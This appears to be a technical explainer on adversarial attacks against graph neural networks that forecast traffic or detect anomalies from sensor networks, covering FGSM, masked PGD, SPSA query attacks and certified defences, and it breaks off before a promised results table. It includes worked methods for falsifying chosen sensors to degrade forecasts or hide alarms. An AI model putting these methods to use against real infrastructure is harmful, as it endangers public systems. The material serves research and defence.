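# Adversarial examples in graph neural networks for time-series and sensor data

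## Neural networks on sensor graphs and what an adversarial example is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes an output for each node of a graph from the data of that node and its neighbours. When the nodes are sensors, a GNN can forecast traffic from roadside speed readings, monitor a water plant or power grid, or recognise a person's activity from sensors that track the body. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make a trained model give a wrong output.

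Researchers first studied adversarial examples on images. The same problem arises in sensor networks, but the conditions differ. An attacker can rarely reach every sensor, and the data arrive as a stream. Because a GNN mixes data from neighbouring sensors, a false reading at one sensor can also corrupt the output for another that the attacker did not alter. GNNs are widely used. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a survey by Bahi (2026), calls them the default choice for data with relational structure and counts traffic forecasting and power systems among their mature applications.

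### The sensor graph

A road might have five speed sensors, numbered 1 to 5 in the direction of travel and spaced a kilometre apart. Each reports the average speed of passing cars every five minutes. When a jam forms at sensor 4, the queue grows backwards and slows the traffic at sensor 3 some minutes later, so the readings at sensor 4 help to predict those at sensor 3. In a sensor graph, the nodes are the sensors, and the edges join sensors whose readings are related in ways like this. The graph for this road has four edges, one between each sensor and the next. Its adjacency matrix A is a table of five rows and five columns, with a 1 for every pair of sensors joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair.

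A real road network needs a rule for drawing the edges. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, measured the distance by road between each pair of sensors and turned it into a weight:

W_ij = exp(−dist(i, j)² / s²) if dist(i, j) ≤ κ, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the standard deviation of all the distances and κ is a cut-off. On the five-sensor line, s is 1 km, so adjacent sensors get a weight of about 0.37 and sensors 2 km apart get about 0.02. A cut-off of 1.5 km would set the second weight to zero. Road distance matters more than straight-line distance, because two sensors on opposite carriageways of a highway may be a few metres apart but record very different speeds.

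Li and colleagues also released two datasets that later work on attacks reuses. METR-LA holds four months of speeds from 207 sensors on the highways of Los Angeles County, from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017. Li and colleagues date it from January to May but describe it as six months of data, which matches its 52,116 five-minute steps. They trained on the first 70% of each dataset and tested on the last 20%.

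### One graph-convolution layer

The standard building block comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, who used it to sort documents by topic from their citations. In symbols, one layer is

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

H is a table with one row of numbers per sensor, initially the sensor's readings. Â is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from each sensor to itself and each entry (i, j) then divided by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of edges at sensors i and j. Multiplying H by Â replaces each sensor's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. W is a matrix of weights that the model learns in training and uses for all sensors alike. σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

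The five-sensor line shows how a false reading spreads. Suppose all five sensors report 60 km/h, H holds only those speeds, and W is 1. Someone lowers the reading at sensor 3 by 15 km/h. Sensors 2, 3 and 4 each have three edges, counting the edge to themselves, so the entries of Â that link sensor 3 to them are all 1/3. After one layer, the values at these three sensors have each dropped by 5, while those at sensors 1 and 5 are unchanged. After a second layer, the drops at sensors 1 to 5 are 2.0, 3.3, 5.0, 3.3 and 2.0. Each further layer spreads the change one more step along the graph. Trained weights can shrink or amplify these drops, and researchers have proved bounds on how much.

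### Adding time

Nothing in the layer above deals with time. A spatiotemporal GNN adds parts that process each sensor's recent history, usually to forecast its next readings. Three designs come up again and again in the literature on attacks:

- **STGCN**, by Yu, Yin and Zhu (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks*, puts a graph convolution between two convolutions over time.
- **DCRNN**, by Li and colleagues, is a recurrent network, which takes in the history one step at a time and carries a memory forward; a graph operation that follows the road both upstream and downstream replaces the usual matrix multiplications inside it.
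- **Graph WaveNet**, by Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, alternates graph convolutions with time convolutions that skip over readings, so that a few layers cover a long history.

STGCN is the easiest to follow by hand. A convolution over time slides a short window of learned weights along each sensor's history. If the window is three readings wide, an hour of history (twelve readings) shrinks to ten values per sensor, each summarising fifteen minutes. The graph convolution then combines the values of neighbouring sensors within each of the ten time steps, and another time convolution shortens the sequence to eight. STGCN stacks two such blocks and adds an output layer for the forecast.

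An attacker who falsifies one reading can affect several forecasts, because the model's input includes past readings. If the input is twelve readings taken five minutes apart, a false value reported at 8:00 stays in the input of every forecast through 8:55.

### Graphs fixed in advance and graphs learned from data

STGCN and DCRNN both take the sensor graph as given. That works on roads, where distance is a fair guide to which sensors matter to each other, but less well where no map exists or where the map misleads. Graph WaveNet can learn a graph instead. It gives every sensor two short lists of numbers, one for its role as a source of influence and one for its role as a receiver, and adjusts them during training along with all the other weights. With the lists stacked into matrices E₁ and E₂, the learned graph is

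Ã = softmax(ReLU(E₁E₂ᵀ))

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and softmax rescales each row into positive shares that add up to 1. Wu and colleagues describe the ReLU step as a way to remove weak connections, but softmax turns a score of zero into a small positive share. In the formula as printed, every sensor therefore feeds every other sensor in a single layer. Distant sensors are then only one step apart, even if most of the shares are tiny.

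Influence is also uneven across sensors. In the graph that Wu and colleagues learned from METR-LA, a sensor near the junction of several main roads influenced most of the others they plotted, while a sensor on a single road had little influence. This information would be useful to an attacker who can choose which sensors to tamper with.

The learned graph is fixed once training ends. False readings can then spread along its edges but cannot change them, although tampering with the training data could. In models with attention, a mechanism that sets each edge's weight from the data at its two ends, a false reading can alter the weights as well as the values passed along the edges.

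### Forecasting and anomaly detection

In forecasting, the model receives the most recent readings from all sensors and predicts the next ones, often twelve steps (one hour) ahead. The usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the gap between forecast and actual reading, ignoring sign, across all sensors and time steps. If the forecasts for the five road sensors miss by 2, 1, 4, 1 and 2 km/h, the MAE is 2 km/h.

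For forecasts one hour ahead on METR-LA, Wu and colleagues list an MAE of 4.59 for STGCN, 3.60 for DCRNN and 3.53 for Graph WaveNet. On PEMS-BAY, where traffic is easier to predict, the figures are 2.49, 2.07 and 1.95. Li and colleagues report that averaging the speeds recorded at the same time in previous weeks gives an MAE of 4.16 on METR-LA, so at this range STGCN did worse than a method without a neural network. These scores are from 2019 and earlier, and they serve here mainly as a baseline, since the simplest measure of an attack is how far it raises the MAE above its normal level.

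Wu and colleagues trained a version of Graph WaveNet that predicted each sensor's readings from that sensor's own history alone. Averaged over all twelve steps, its MAE was 3.58 on METR-LA and 1.80 on PEMS-BAY, against 3.04 and 1.58 for the full model. Sharing data between sensors thus cut the error by about 15% on METR-LA and 12% on PEMS-BAY. An operator would have to give up this gain to completely stop false readings from spreading between sensors.

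Anomaly detection can use the same kind of model. The system forecasts each reading and raises an alarm if the gap between the forecast and the actual reading exceeds a threshold, which the operator typically sets from the gaps seen in normal operation. If the forecast for sensor 3 is 58 km/h, the actual reading is 31 and the threshold is 15, the gap is 27 and the alarm goes off. An attacker who wants to hide the event can falsify the reading at sensor 3 so that it is close to the forecast, or falsify the readings at neighbouring sensors to lower the forecast. If the forecast drops to 45, the gap is only 14 and there is no alarm. Falsifying readings to widen the gap instead can produce a false alarm.

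### Adversarial examples and how attackers compute them

The idea comes from image classification. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits its discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others, who found that image classifiers fail on pictures that people cannot tell apart from correctly classified ones. In the best-known case, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, and the classifier's answer changed to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

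Formally, the attacker looks for the input x′ that makes the model's loss as large as possible while staying close to the original x:

maximise L(x′, y; θ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, y is the right answer, and θ is the model's weights. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is the maximum size allowed. The most common choice is the maximum norm, which limits the change in each pixel or reading to at most ε.

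Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes matter because neural networks behave largely like linear functions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε of 0.007, the score rises by 7, although no input has visibly changed. Random noise does far less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. This is also a reason to treat sensor faults and deliberate attacks as separate problems.

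The argument implies that, other things being equal, an attacker who controls a few sensors needs much larger changes per reading than someone who can change every pixel of a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues did not draw this conclusion themselves. An hour of readings from all of METR-LA is only 2,484 numbers, and an attacker with ten sensors controls 120 of them.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, does the calculation in one step:

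x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the model on the original input, computes the loss, and then computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which shows for each input number whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss, and how steeply. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every number by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker puts that answer in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

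Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

and it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
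3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any number that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range. This is the projection Π.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Suppose the attacker controls sensors 2 and 4 on the five-sensor line and can change each reading by at most 5 km/h, in steps of 2 km/h. The reading at sensor 2 might go from 60 to 62, then 64, then 66, which the projection cuts back to 65. If the gradient for sensor 4 changes sign between steps, its reading stops rising and starts to fall, whereas FGSM would have fixed both directions at the start.

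Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which has been a standard test ever since. But their evidence comes from image classifiers and may not apply to a forecaster that receives false readings from only a few sensors.

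To apply PGD to a sensor graph, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, multiply each step by a mask that is 1 for the sensors under attack and 0 for all others. The perturbation budget then limits both how many sensors the attacker may change and by how much. Their main experiments allow changes to 10% of the sensors, with an ε of 0.5 on speeds scaled to between 0 and 1. On a road where speeds range from 0 to 110 km/h, this allows a reading to be wrong by up to 55 km/h. They describe the limit as one that humans would not perceive, which is hard to reconcile with an error that large.

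The controlled sensors are those whose readings the attacker can change under the mask, and the target sensors are those whose forecast or alarm the attacker wants to make wrong. Falsifying sensor 3's readings to spoil its own forecast is a direct attack, while falsifying the readings of sensors 2 and 4 to spoil sensor 3's forecast is an indirect attack, which has no counterpart in classifying a single image.

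### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker feeds false inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model itself is faulty. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, class attacks on traffic prediction as evasion. They also hold the graph fixed, reasoning that nobody can easily change a road network. Liu and colleagues leave the graph unchanged too, but because they regard it as part of the model and therefore out of the attacker's reach.

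Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, but can still estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and watching the output. The attacker can also train a stand-in for the model, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. Surrogates are useful because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, an input that fools one model often fools others with a different design.

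Grey-box attacks fall in between, but papers define them differently. Zhu and colleagues call an attack "semi-black-box" when the attacker knows part of the model. Liu and colleagues' grey-box attacker knows the entire model and all the current readings, and lacks only the true future speeds. Most people would call this a white-box attacker, but Liu and colleagues reserve that term for one who also knows the future speeds. No real attacker does, so their white-box results show a worst case. In any attack on a forecast, the attacker has to estimate the future values, because the loss compares the forecast with a reading that does not exist yet.

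The table sets the two settings side by side.

| | Image classifier | Sensor-graph model |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the input? | Usually the attacker, down to every pixel | The attacker at a few sensors, the operator at the rest |
| Is the right answer known at attack time? | Yes, anyone can see what the picture shows | Not in forecasting, because the reading lies in the future |
| How far does one change spread? | No further than the label of that image | To the outputs for other sensors, and to later forecasts |
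| What counts as a small change? | One that the eye cannot see | No agreed standard; studies limit the number of sensors and the change per reading |
| What counts as success? | A wrong label | A larger forecast error, a missed alarm or a false alarm |

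## Mathematical results on how a false reading spreads

Researchers have proved several upper bounds on how far a false reading can travel through a GNN and how much it can change the outputs. These bounds describe the worst case, which may be much worse than what an attack achieves in practice. A certificate is a stronger result, because it guarantees that no attack within a stated limit changes a particular model's output on a particular input. Certificates exist for both GNNs and time-series models, but the GNN certificates were tested on citation networks and the time-series certificates on models without a graph.

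### How averaging dilutes a change and learned weights amplify it

Take the line of five road sensors again, with a layer that replaces each value with the plain average of that sensor and its neighbours. Someone raises the reading at sensor 3 by 15 mph. The values then shift as follows, in mph:

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Sensor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
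| After one layer | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After two layers | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Sensor 1 has only one neighbour, so its shift after two layers is the average of 0 and 5, which is 2.5. Kipf and Welling's scaling gives 2.0 because it weights the edge to that neighbour by 0.41 instead of 0.5.

With plain averaging, no output can move further than the false reading did, because an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. The more neighbours a sensor has, the less its average moves. If 14 neighbours have correct readings and one is off by 15 mph, the average moves by just 1 mph. But the error also reaches more sensors with each layer, so the shifts in the table still add up to 15 after one layer and almost 17 after two.

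A trained layer also multiplies by the weight matrix W, and nothing in ordinary training keeps W small. Suppose each sensor supplies its current speed and its speed five minutes ago, and the model has learned to take three times the current speed minus twice the earlier one, a sensible way to extend a trend. If the speed has just dropped from 60 to 55 mph, the result is 45, and in steady traffic at 60 it is 60. If an attacker raises the current reading at sensor 3 by 15 mph and lowers the earlier one by 15, the weighted sum at that sensor rises by 75. After averaging, sensors 2, 3 and 4 are each off by 25 mph, although no single reading changed by more than 15. The model can still be accurate on unaltered data, because the two large terms mostly cancel there.

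The spectral norm of W measures this amplification as the largest factor by which W can lengthen a list of numbers, about 3.6 in the example. In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) derived a bound on the expected, rather than worst-case, effect of attacks on node data and used it to design GCORN, a variant of Kipf and Welling's network. As Abbahaddou (2025) explains in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, GCORN constrains its weight matrices during training to be orthonormal, so they can rotate a list of numbers but not lengthen it. The tests covered the classification of nodes and whole graphs. A forecasting network may need large weights of opposite sign to follow a trend, so the constraint could reduce accuracy more in forecasting.

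### An upper limit on the total change

Liu and colleagues, who adapted PGD to a limited set of traffic sensors, also proved a limit on how much such an attack can change the output. Their Theorem 1 is

‖Z − Z′‖² ≤ (λβC)^(2L) · ε² · η

- Z and Z′ are the final layer's outputs for the true and the falsified readings. The left side adds up the squared differences over all sensors.
- L is the number of layers.
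- λ is an upper limit on the spectral norm of the weight matrix in every layer.
- β is the largest factor by which the activation function (the non-linear function at the end of a layer) can stretch a difference. For ReLU it is 1.
- C is the largest number of neighbours that any sensor has.
- ε limits the change at each controlled sensor, and η is the number of controlled sensors.

The proof tracks the squared difference between the true and the false version through a single layer:

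1. The activation function multiplies the squared difference at each sensor by at most β².
2. Each sensor adds up differences from at most C neighbours. The square of a sum of C numbers is at most C times the sum of their squares, which gives a factor of C.
3. Each sensor also passes its own difference on to at most C neighbours, so the total over the graph counts it up to C times. This gives another factor of C.
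4. The weight matrix multiplies the squared difference by at most λ².

One layer therefore multiplies the total by at most (λβC)², and L layers multiply it by at most (λβC)²ᴸ. At the input, η sensors contribute at most ε² each.

On the five-sensor line, C is 3 (each sensor counts as its own neighbour), λ and β are 1, L is 2, ε is 15 and η is 1. The theorem limits the squared change to 81 × 225 = 18,225, so the change is at most 135 mph. The shifts in the table give 7.7 mph. Much of the gap comes from the edge weights, which the proof drops without comment. Dropping them is valid only if no weight exceeds 1, and it treats an average as a sum. Keeping the largest weight on the line, one half, would lower the limit from 135 to 34 mph.

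On a real network, the limit can be too high to be useful. In the Los Angeles data, 10% of the 207 sensors is 20, so with an ε of 0.5, ε²η is 5. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 14 neighbours per sensor in their Los Angeles graph, so C is at least 14. With two layers and λ and β again at 1, the theorem's limit on the squared change is about 192,000. Yet if every forecast stays within the scaled range of 0 to 1, the total squared change across twelve forecasts for each of 207 sensors cannot exceed 2,484. The strongest attack that Liu and colleagues ran on this dataset raised the MAE by 25%.

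The printed bound is also too low in one respect, because its last step treats ε as a limit on a sensor's whole history, while the experiments apply it to each reading. With twelve readings per sensor, the right-hand side would be twelve times larger. The layer in the proof does not process time, so for STGCN or Graph WaveNet the constants would have to cover the time convolutions too.

Under the theorem, doubling the permitted change per reading at most doubles the limit on the output change (before squaring), while doubling the number of controlled sensors raises it by a factor of only 1.4. Each additional layer multiplies the limit by λβC. This suggests that sparse graphs, few layers and small weights should help, but these are only hints because the theorem gives only an upper limit. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the error grew with ε at first and then fell slightly, which is consistent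 with the theorem but not explained by it.

### Which sensors a false reading can reach

Theorem 1 gives a single total for the whole graph and does not show where the damage falls. Zhu and colleagues derived a limit for each sensor separately. For a model with L graph-convolution layers, the squared change in the forecast for sensor i is at most

M · W^L · ‖(Â^L)ᵢ |U|‖²

U is the table of changes to the readings, with one row per sensor, and |U| contains their absolute values. W is now a single number that limits the size of the weights, and M is the corresponding limit for the model's output stage. (Â^L)ᵢ is row i of the L-th power of the scaled adjacency matrix. Its entry for sensor h is the combined weight of all L-step routes from h to i, including routes that stay in place for a step.

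If no such route exists, the entry is zero and a false reading at h cannot affect the forecast for i. On the five-sensor line with two layers, the entries for sensor 3 are 0.14, 0.22, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.14. Multiplying them by a false 15 mph gives the same shifts that Kipf and Welling's scaling produces with weights of 1. The limit is much tighter than Theorem 1's here because it keeps the edge weights.

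Zhu and colleagues note that most traffic models of this kind have no more than three graph-convolution layers, so an attack has only local effects. They checked this by attacking one sensor in each of three models. The effect fell mainly on that sensor and those one or two steps away, and faded with distance. An attacker who wants to degrade a whole network would therefore scatter the controlled sensors. Spoiling the forecast for a particular road requires control of a sensor within L steps of it, where L is the number of graph-convolution layers. An operator can list those sensors and protect them first.

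How useful such a list is depends on the graph. In Zhu and colleagues' Hong Kong graph, where a road has two neighbours on average, two steps typically lead to about four other roads. In the Los Angeles graph, where each sensor has 14 neighbours on average, two steps could lead to as many as 196 of the other 206 sensors, though overlaps make the real number smaller. The argument also assumes a fixed, sparse graph and a fixed number of graph operations. A learned graph like Graph WaveNet's can put every sensor one step from every other. DCRNN repeats its graph operation at each time step and carries the result forward, so an old reading can affect sensors much further away than a recent one can.

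### Randomised smoothing

The limits above apply to any model with the given constants, which is why they are so loose. Testing a model against known attacks has the opposite weakness, since somebody may later find a stronger attack. Certificates avoid both problems by checking one model on one input. Most certificates for GNNs apply only to a specific architecture, as Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, point out. Randomised smoothing is more flexible: it turns an existing classifier, whatever its design, into a new one that takes a majority vote. For an anomaly detector it works like this:

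1. Make many copies of the current readings and add fresh random noise to each copy.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Raise the alarm if more than half of the copies trigger it.

An attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, and the vote cannot change much, whatever the detector does inside. Suppose a share p of the copies triggers the alarm and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After any change of total size r, the share is still at least

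Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ at 5 mph and 90% of the copies in favour of an alarm, a change of 2.5 mph leaves at least 78% in favour. The guaranteed share drops to half at 6.4 mph, and this is the certified radius.

The radius measures the total change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. An attacker who shifts one sensor's last twelve readings by 2 mph each makes a total change of 6.9 mph, which is outside the guarantee. More noise widens the radius but gives the detector worse data. Because nobody can run infinitely many copies, the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

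### Certificates for forecasts

Because forecasts are numbers, smoothing averages the forecasts from the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, applied this to models that forecast one series at a time. Smoothing improved the forecasts under moderate to strong attacks in most cases, sometimes made them slightly worse under weak ones, and required no retraining.

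Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, extended the method to several linked series, which is closer to a sensor network. Their model outputs a probability distribution. G(z) is the probability that every forecast value is at or below the corresponding value in z, and G_δ(z) is the same probability after the attacker has added the changes δ to the input. For d series, they prove that

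|G(z) − G_δ(z)| ≤ (√d / σ) · ‖δ‖ for every z

A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the guarantee sets no useful limit once the total change ‖δ‖ reaches σ/√d. With a σ of 5 mph, this happens at 1.6 mph for ten series and would happen at 0.35 mph, spread over all readings, for the 207 sensors in Los Angeles. The factor √d looks avoidable, because the overlap between two normal noise distributions depends only on ‖δ‖/σ. By that argument, a total change of 5 mph could move any of these probabilities by at most 0.38, however many sensors there are. But limiting the probabilities does not limit the forecast in mph, since a small chance of an extreme value can move the average a long way.

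The experiments also differ slightly from the theorem, which assumes noise of the same size on every reading, while Liu, Park and colleagues used noise in proportion to the reading. They tested DeepVAR, a recurrent forecaster that is not a GNN, on ten series at a time. On electricity data, when a PGD-based attack altered one of the nine series other than the target, smoothing reduced the loss (an error measure for forecasts that come with probabilities) from 0.341 to 0.283. When the attack altered all nine, the loss was 0.828 without smoothing and 0.833 with it. Against an attack that picks its series at random from a learned distribution, smoothing raised the loss from 0.436 to 0.594 when the attacker altered about one series.

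Much of the benefit may come from the smoothed model's training on noisy data rather than from smoothing. A model with the same training but no smoothing had a loss of 0.295 under the PGD-based attack on one series, nearly as low as the smoothed model's.

### A certificate for anomaly detection

Certificates suit alarms better, because an alarm's output is a yes or a no. But the usual measure of change, Euclidean distance, works poorly for time series. Suppose the true speeds are 60, 60, 30, 60, 60 and the false ones are 60, 30, 60, 60, 60. The dip comes only one step early, but the Euclidean distance is about 42 mph. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first lines up the two series, allowing a reading to match one at a nearby time, and then measures the remaining difference, which is zero here.

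Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, present what they call the first certificate for this distance. They add noise to many copies of a window of 50 time steps, have the detector score each copy, and compare the median score with the alarm threshold. This gives an ordinary certified radius r, which they convert into a DTW radius e:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise

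The gap for each reading is the difference between it and the highest or lowest reading within four time steps, whichever is further away. M is the largest gap in the window, and R is the square root of the sum of all squared gaps. R is large if the series fluctuates a lot, because small shifts in time can then change many readings. If there is one sensor, r is 0.5 (on the scale of the model's input) and every gap is 0.05, then R is 0.35 and e is 0.31. If every gap is 0.1 instead, R is 0.71 and there is no guarantee.

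The formula appears to give too large a value for the DTW radius e. Its proof requires every series within DTW distance e to lie within the ordinary radius r, and it relies on a quick lower estimate of the DTW distance. In the example, moving each reading by its gap of 0.05 plus another 0.021 takes the series just outside r, but the lower estimate is then only 0.15, about half of e. This estimate supports a radius of only r − R. If that is right, the published radii are too large, although the share of inputs with some guarantee stays the same. The same proof also shows that the ordinary certificate already covers every false series that the DTW certificate covers.

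On a dataset of water readings, DeepSVDDTS, one of the three detectors tested, had a non-zero radius for 99.5% of inputs, with an average of 0.189. Its F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed anomalies against false alarms, stayed at about 0.51. Another detector, TimesNet, had a guarantee for 99.1% of inputs, but smoothing lowered its F1-score from 0.78 to 0.55. On the SWAN dataset, TimesNet had a guarantee for only 11% of inputs.

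These shares do not measure accuracy. On credit-card data, the third detector, COUTA, had a guarantee for 99.9% of inputs but an F1-score of only 0.003. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues also attacked COUTA on the water data with a DTW budget of 1.0, far beyond its average radius of 0.07. The attack reduced the F1-score from 0.52 to 0.24 without a defence, but the score was 0.53 with their defence. This test result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover it. None of the three detectors is a GNN, but the method needs only an anomaly score, so an operator could apply it to a GNN detector without retraining.

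### A certificate against an attacker who rewrites whole sensors

The certificates so far protect against small changes to any number of readings. Someone who has taken over a sensor can report anything, so a limit on the number of controlled sensors is more realistic than a limit on the size of the change. Scholten and colleagues certify GNNs against an attacker who can replace all the data at up to ρ nodes. They run the GNN thousands of times, each time deleting each edge with probability p_d and masking all the data of each node with probability p_a, instead of adding noise. The output for a node is the majority vote over these runs.

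If no data from a controlled node reach the target in a given run, the attacker cannot have influenced that run. Let Δ be the probability that some such data do get through. The attacker can then change the vote share of any answer by at most Δ, and the majority is safe if

p_top − Δ > p_second + Δ

where p_top and p_second are the shares of the two leading answers. With masking alone, Δ is 1 − p_a^ρ. A masking rate of 85% gives 0.15 for one controlled node, 0.48 for four and 0.56 for five. No vote can survive a Δ above one half, so four nodes is the maximum at this setting, and even that requires a nearly unanimous vote.

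Deleting edges improves the guarantee against distant nodes, because their data must cross several edges. Suppose a two-layer GNN is used to decide whether to raise an alarm at sensor 3 on the five-sensor line, with p_d at 0.31 and p_a at 0.794, a setting that Scholten and colleagues used. Data from sensor 2 get through with probability 0.69 × 0.206, or 14%, and data from sensor 1 with probability 10%. If the attacker controls sensors 2 and 4, Δ is 0.26. If 80% of the runs output an alarm, at least 54% will still do so whatever those two sensors report. If the attacker instead controls sensor 3 and one neighbour, Δ is 0.32 and the guarantee fails.

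The number of values per node does not matter, so an hour of false readings from one sensor would count the same as a single false reading. Computing the certificates for Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers linked by citations, took 17 seconds, while an earlier method with weaker guarantees took up to 25 minutes.

Scholten and colleagues tested the method only on citation networks, where the task is to sort papers by topic. It would carry over to alarms, but not to a forecast in mph, which isn't decided by majority vote. The high masking rate is also an obstacle. At 79%, only one of the five road sensors remains in an average run, and the vote is clear only if the remaining data are usually enough to decide. Deleting edges also helps only when the graph is sparse. In a learned graph that joins all 207 Los Angeles sensors to each other, any two sensors are connected by 206 routes of one or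 two steps, and random deletion would almost never cut them all.

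## Simulated attacks that degrade a whole traffic forecast

In 2021 and 2022, three research groups simulated attacks meant to degrade the forecast for an entire road network. Without tampering with any real sensors, they replaced some of the speeds in recorded traffic data with false ones, fed the altered data to trained models and measured how much the forecasts changed.

These attacks differ from attacks on images in two ways. The attacker does not know the true future speed, and can reach only some of the sensors. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, call these problems the "temporal gap" and the "spatial gap". To deal with them, each group used its own substitute for the future speed and its own method of choosing a few sensors.

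### Estimating gradients from queries alone

In a simulated black-box attack, Zhu and colleagues used the model's own forecast from the true readings as a stand-in for the future speed and counted any deviation from it as damage. They justified this by arguing that nobody would bother to attack a forecast that was already bad.

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Changing one reading at a time takes two queries per reading, or 480 for an hour of data from 20 sensors. Zhu and colleagues instead used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which changes all the readings at once and needs only two queries:

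gradient ≈ [Φ(U + cΔ) − Φ(U − cΔ)] / (2cΔ)

U is the table of changes made so far, Φ is the total damage across the network, and c is a small step. Δ is a table of random signs, +1 or −1, one for each reading the attacker controls. The attacker divides by each entry of Δ separately, so the estimates for all readings have the same size and differ only in sign.

Suppose the attacker controls one reading each at sensors 2 and 4 on the five-sensor line. Lowering the reading by 1 km/h adds 0.3 to the damage at sensor 2 and 0.1 at sensor 4, but the attacker does not know this. In the first trial, the attacker tests both readings at 1 km/h below their original values, then at 1 km/h above. The damage rises by 0.4 in the first case and falls by 0.4 in the second, so the estimate is 0.4 for both sensors. In the second trial, the attacker lowers sensor 2 while raising sensor 4, then does the reverse.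 The damage changes by 0.2 each way, which gives estimates of 0.2 for sensor 2 and −0.2 for sensor 4, the latter with the wrong sign. Averaging the two trials gives the true values, 0.3 and 0.1, because the errors cancel out. SPSA relies on this cancellation over many steps that each take little computation.

After each step, the attacker brings any reading outside the permitted range back within it. The range was wide, allowing false readings from zero to one and a half times the true speed. Zhu and colleagues ran 30,000 rounds per attack, for a total of 60,000 queries. If new readings arrive every five minutes, the attacker would have to make 200 queries per second to finish before the data change. The attacker would also need an interface that accepts invented readings for testing, which the operator of a traffic centre has little reason to offer. Zhu and colleagues recommend updating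 the model frequently, because their attack depends on extensive trial and error.

### Choosing sensors on a budget

Zhu and colleagues treat the choice of sensors as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Each sensor has a cost, and the total cost must stay within a budget. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used a greedy rule:

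1. Run SPSA for 100 rounds with all sensors under attack, and note how far the forecast for each sensor moves.
2. Divide this figure by the cost of the sensor.
3. Take the sensor with the highest ratio, then the next highest, until the budget runs out.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the cost could reflect how well a city protects each sensor, but in their experiments it is the number of edges at the sensor. The rule divides the change in a sensor's forecast by this cost and picks the sensor with the highest ratio first. A sensor with two edges and a change of 6 km/h has a ratio of 3, so it is picked before a sensor with 12 edges and a change of 12 km/h, which has a ratio of 1. The attacker has to know the graph to count the edges, although Zhu and colleagues present the method as one that does not require this knowledge.

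They attacked three models that forecast five minutes ahead: STGCN, T-GCN (which combines graph convolutions with a recurrent network) and A3T-GCN (which adds attention to T-GCN). The data were one week of speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles (LA) and one month of speeds from 179 roads in Hong Kong (HK). The table shows how many km/h the average forecast moved with a budget of 50 edges. PageRank is computed from the graph alone and is high for sensors with many well-connected neighbours.

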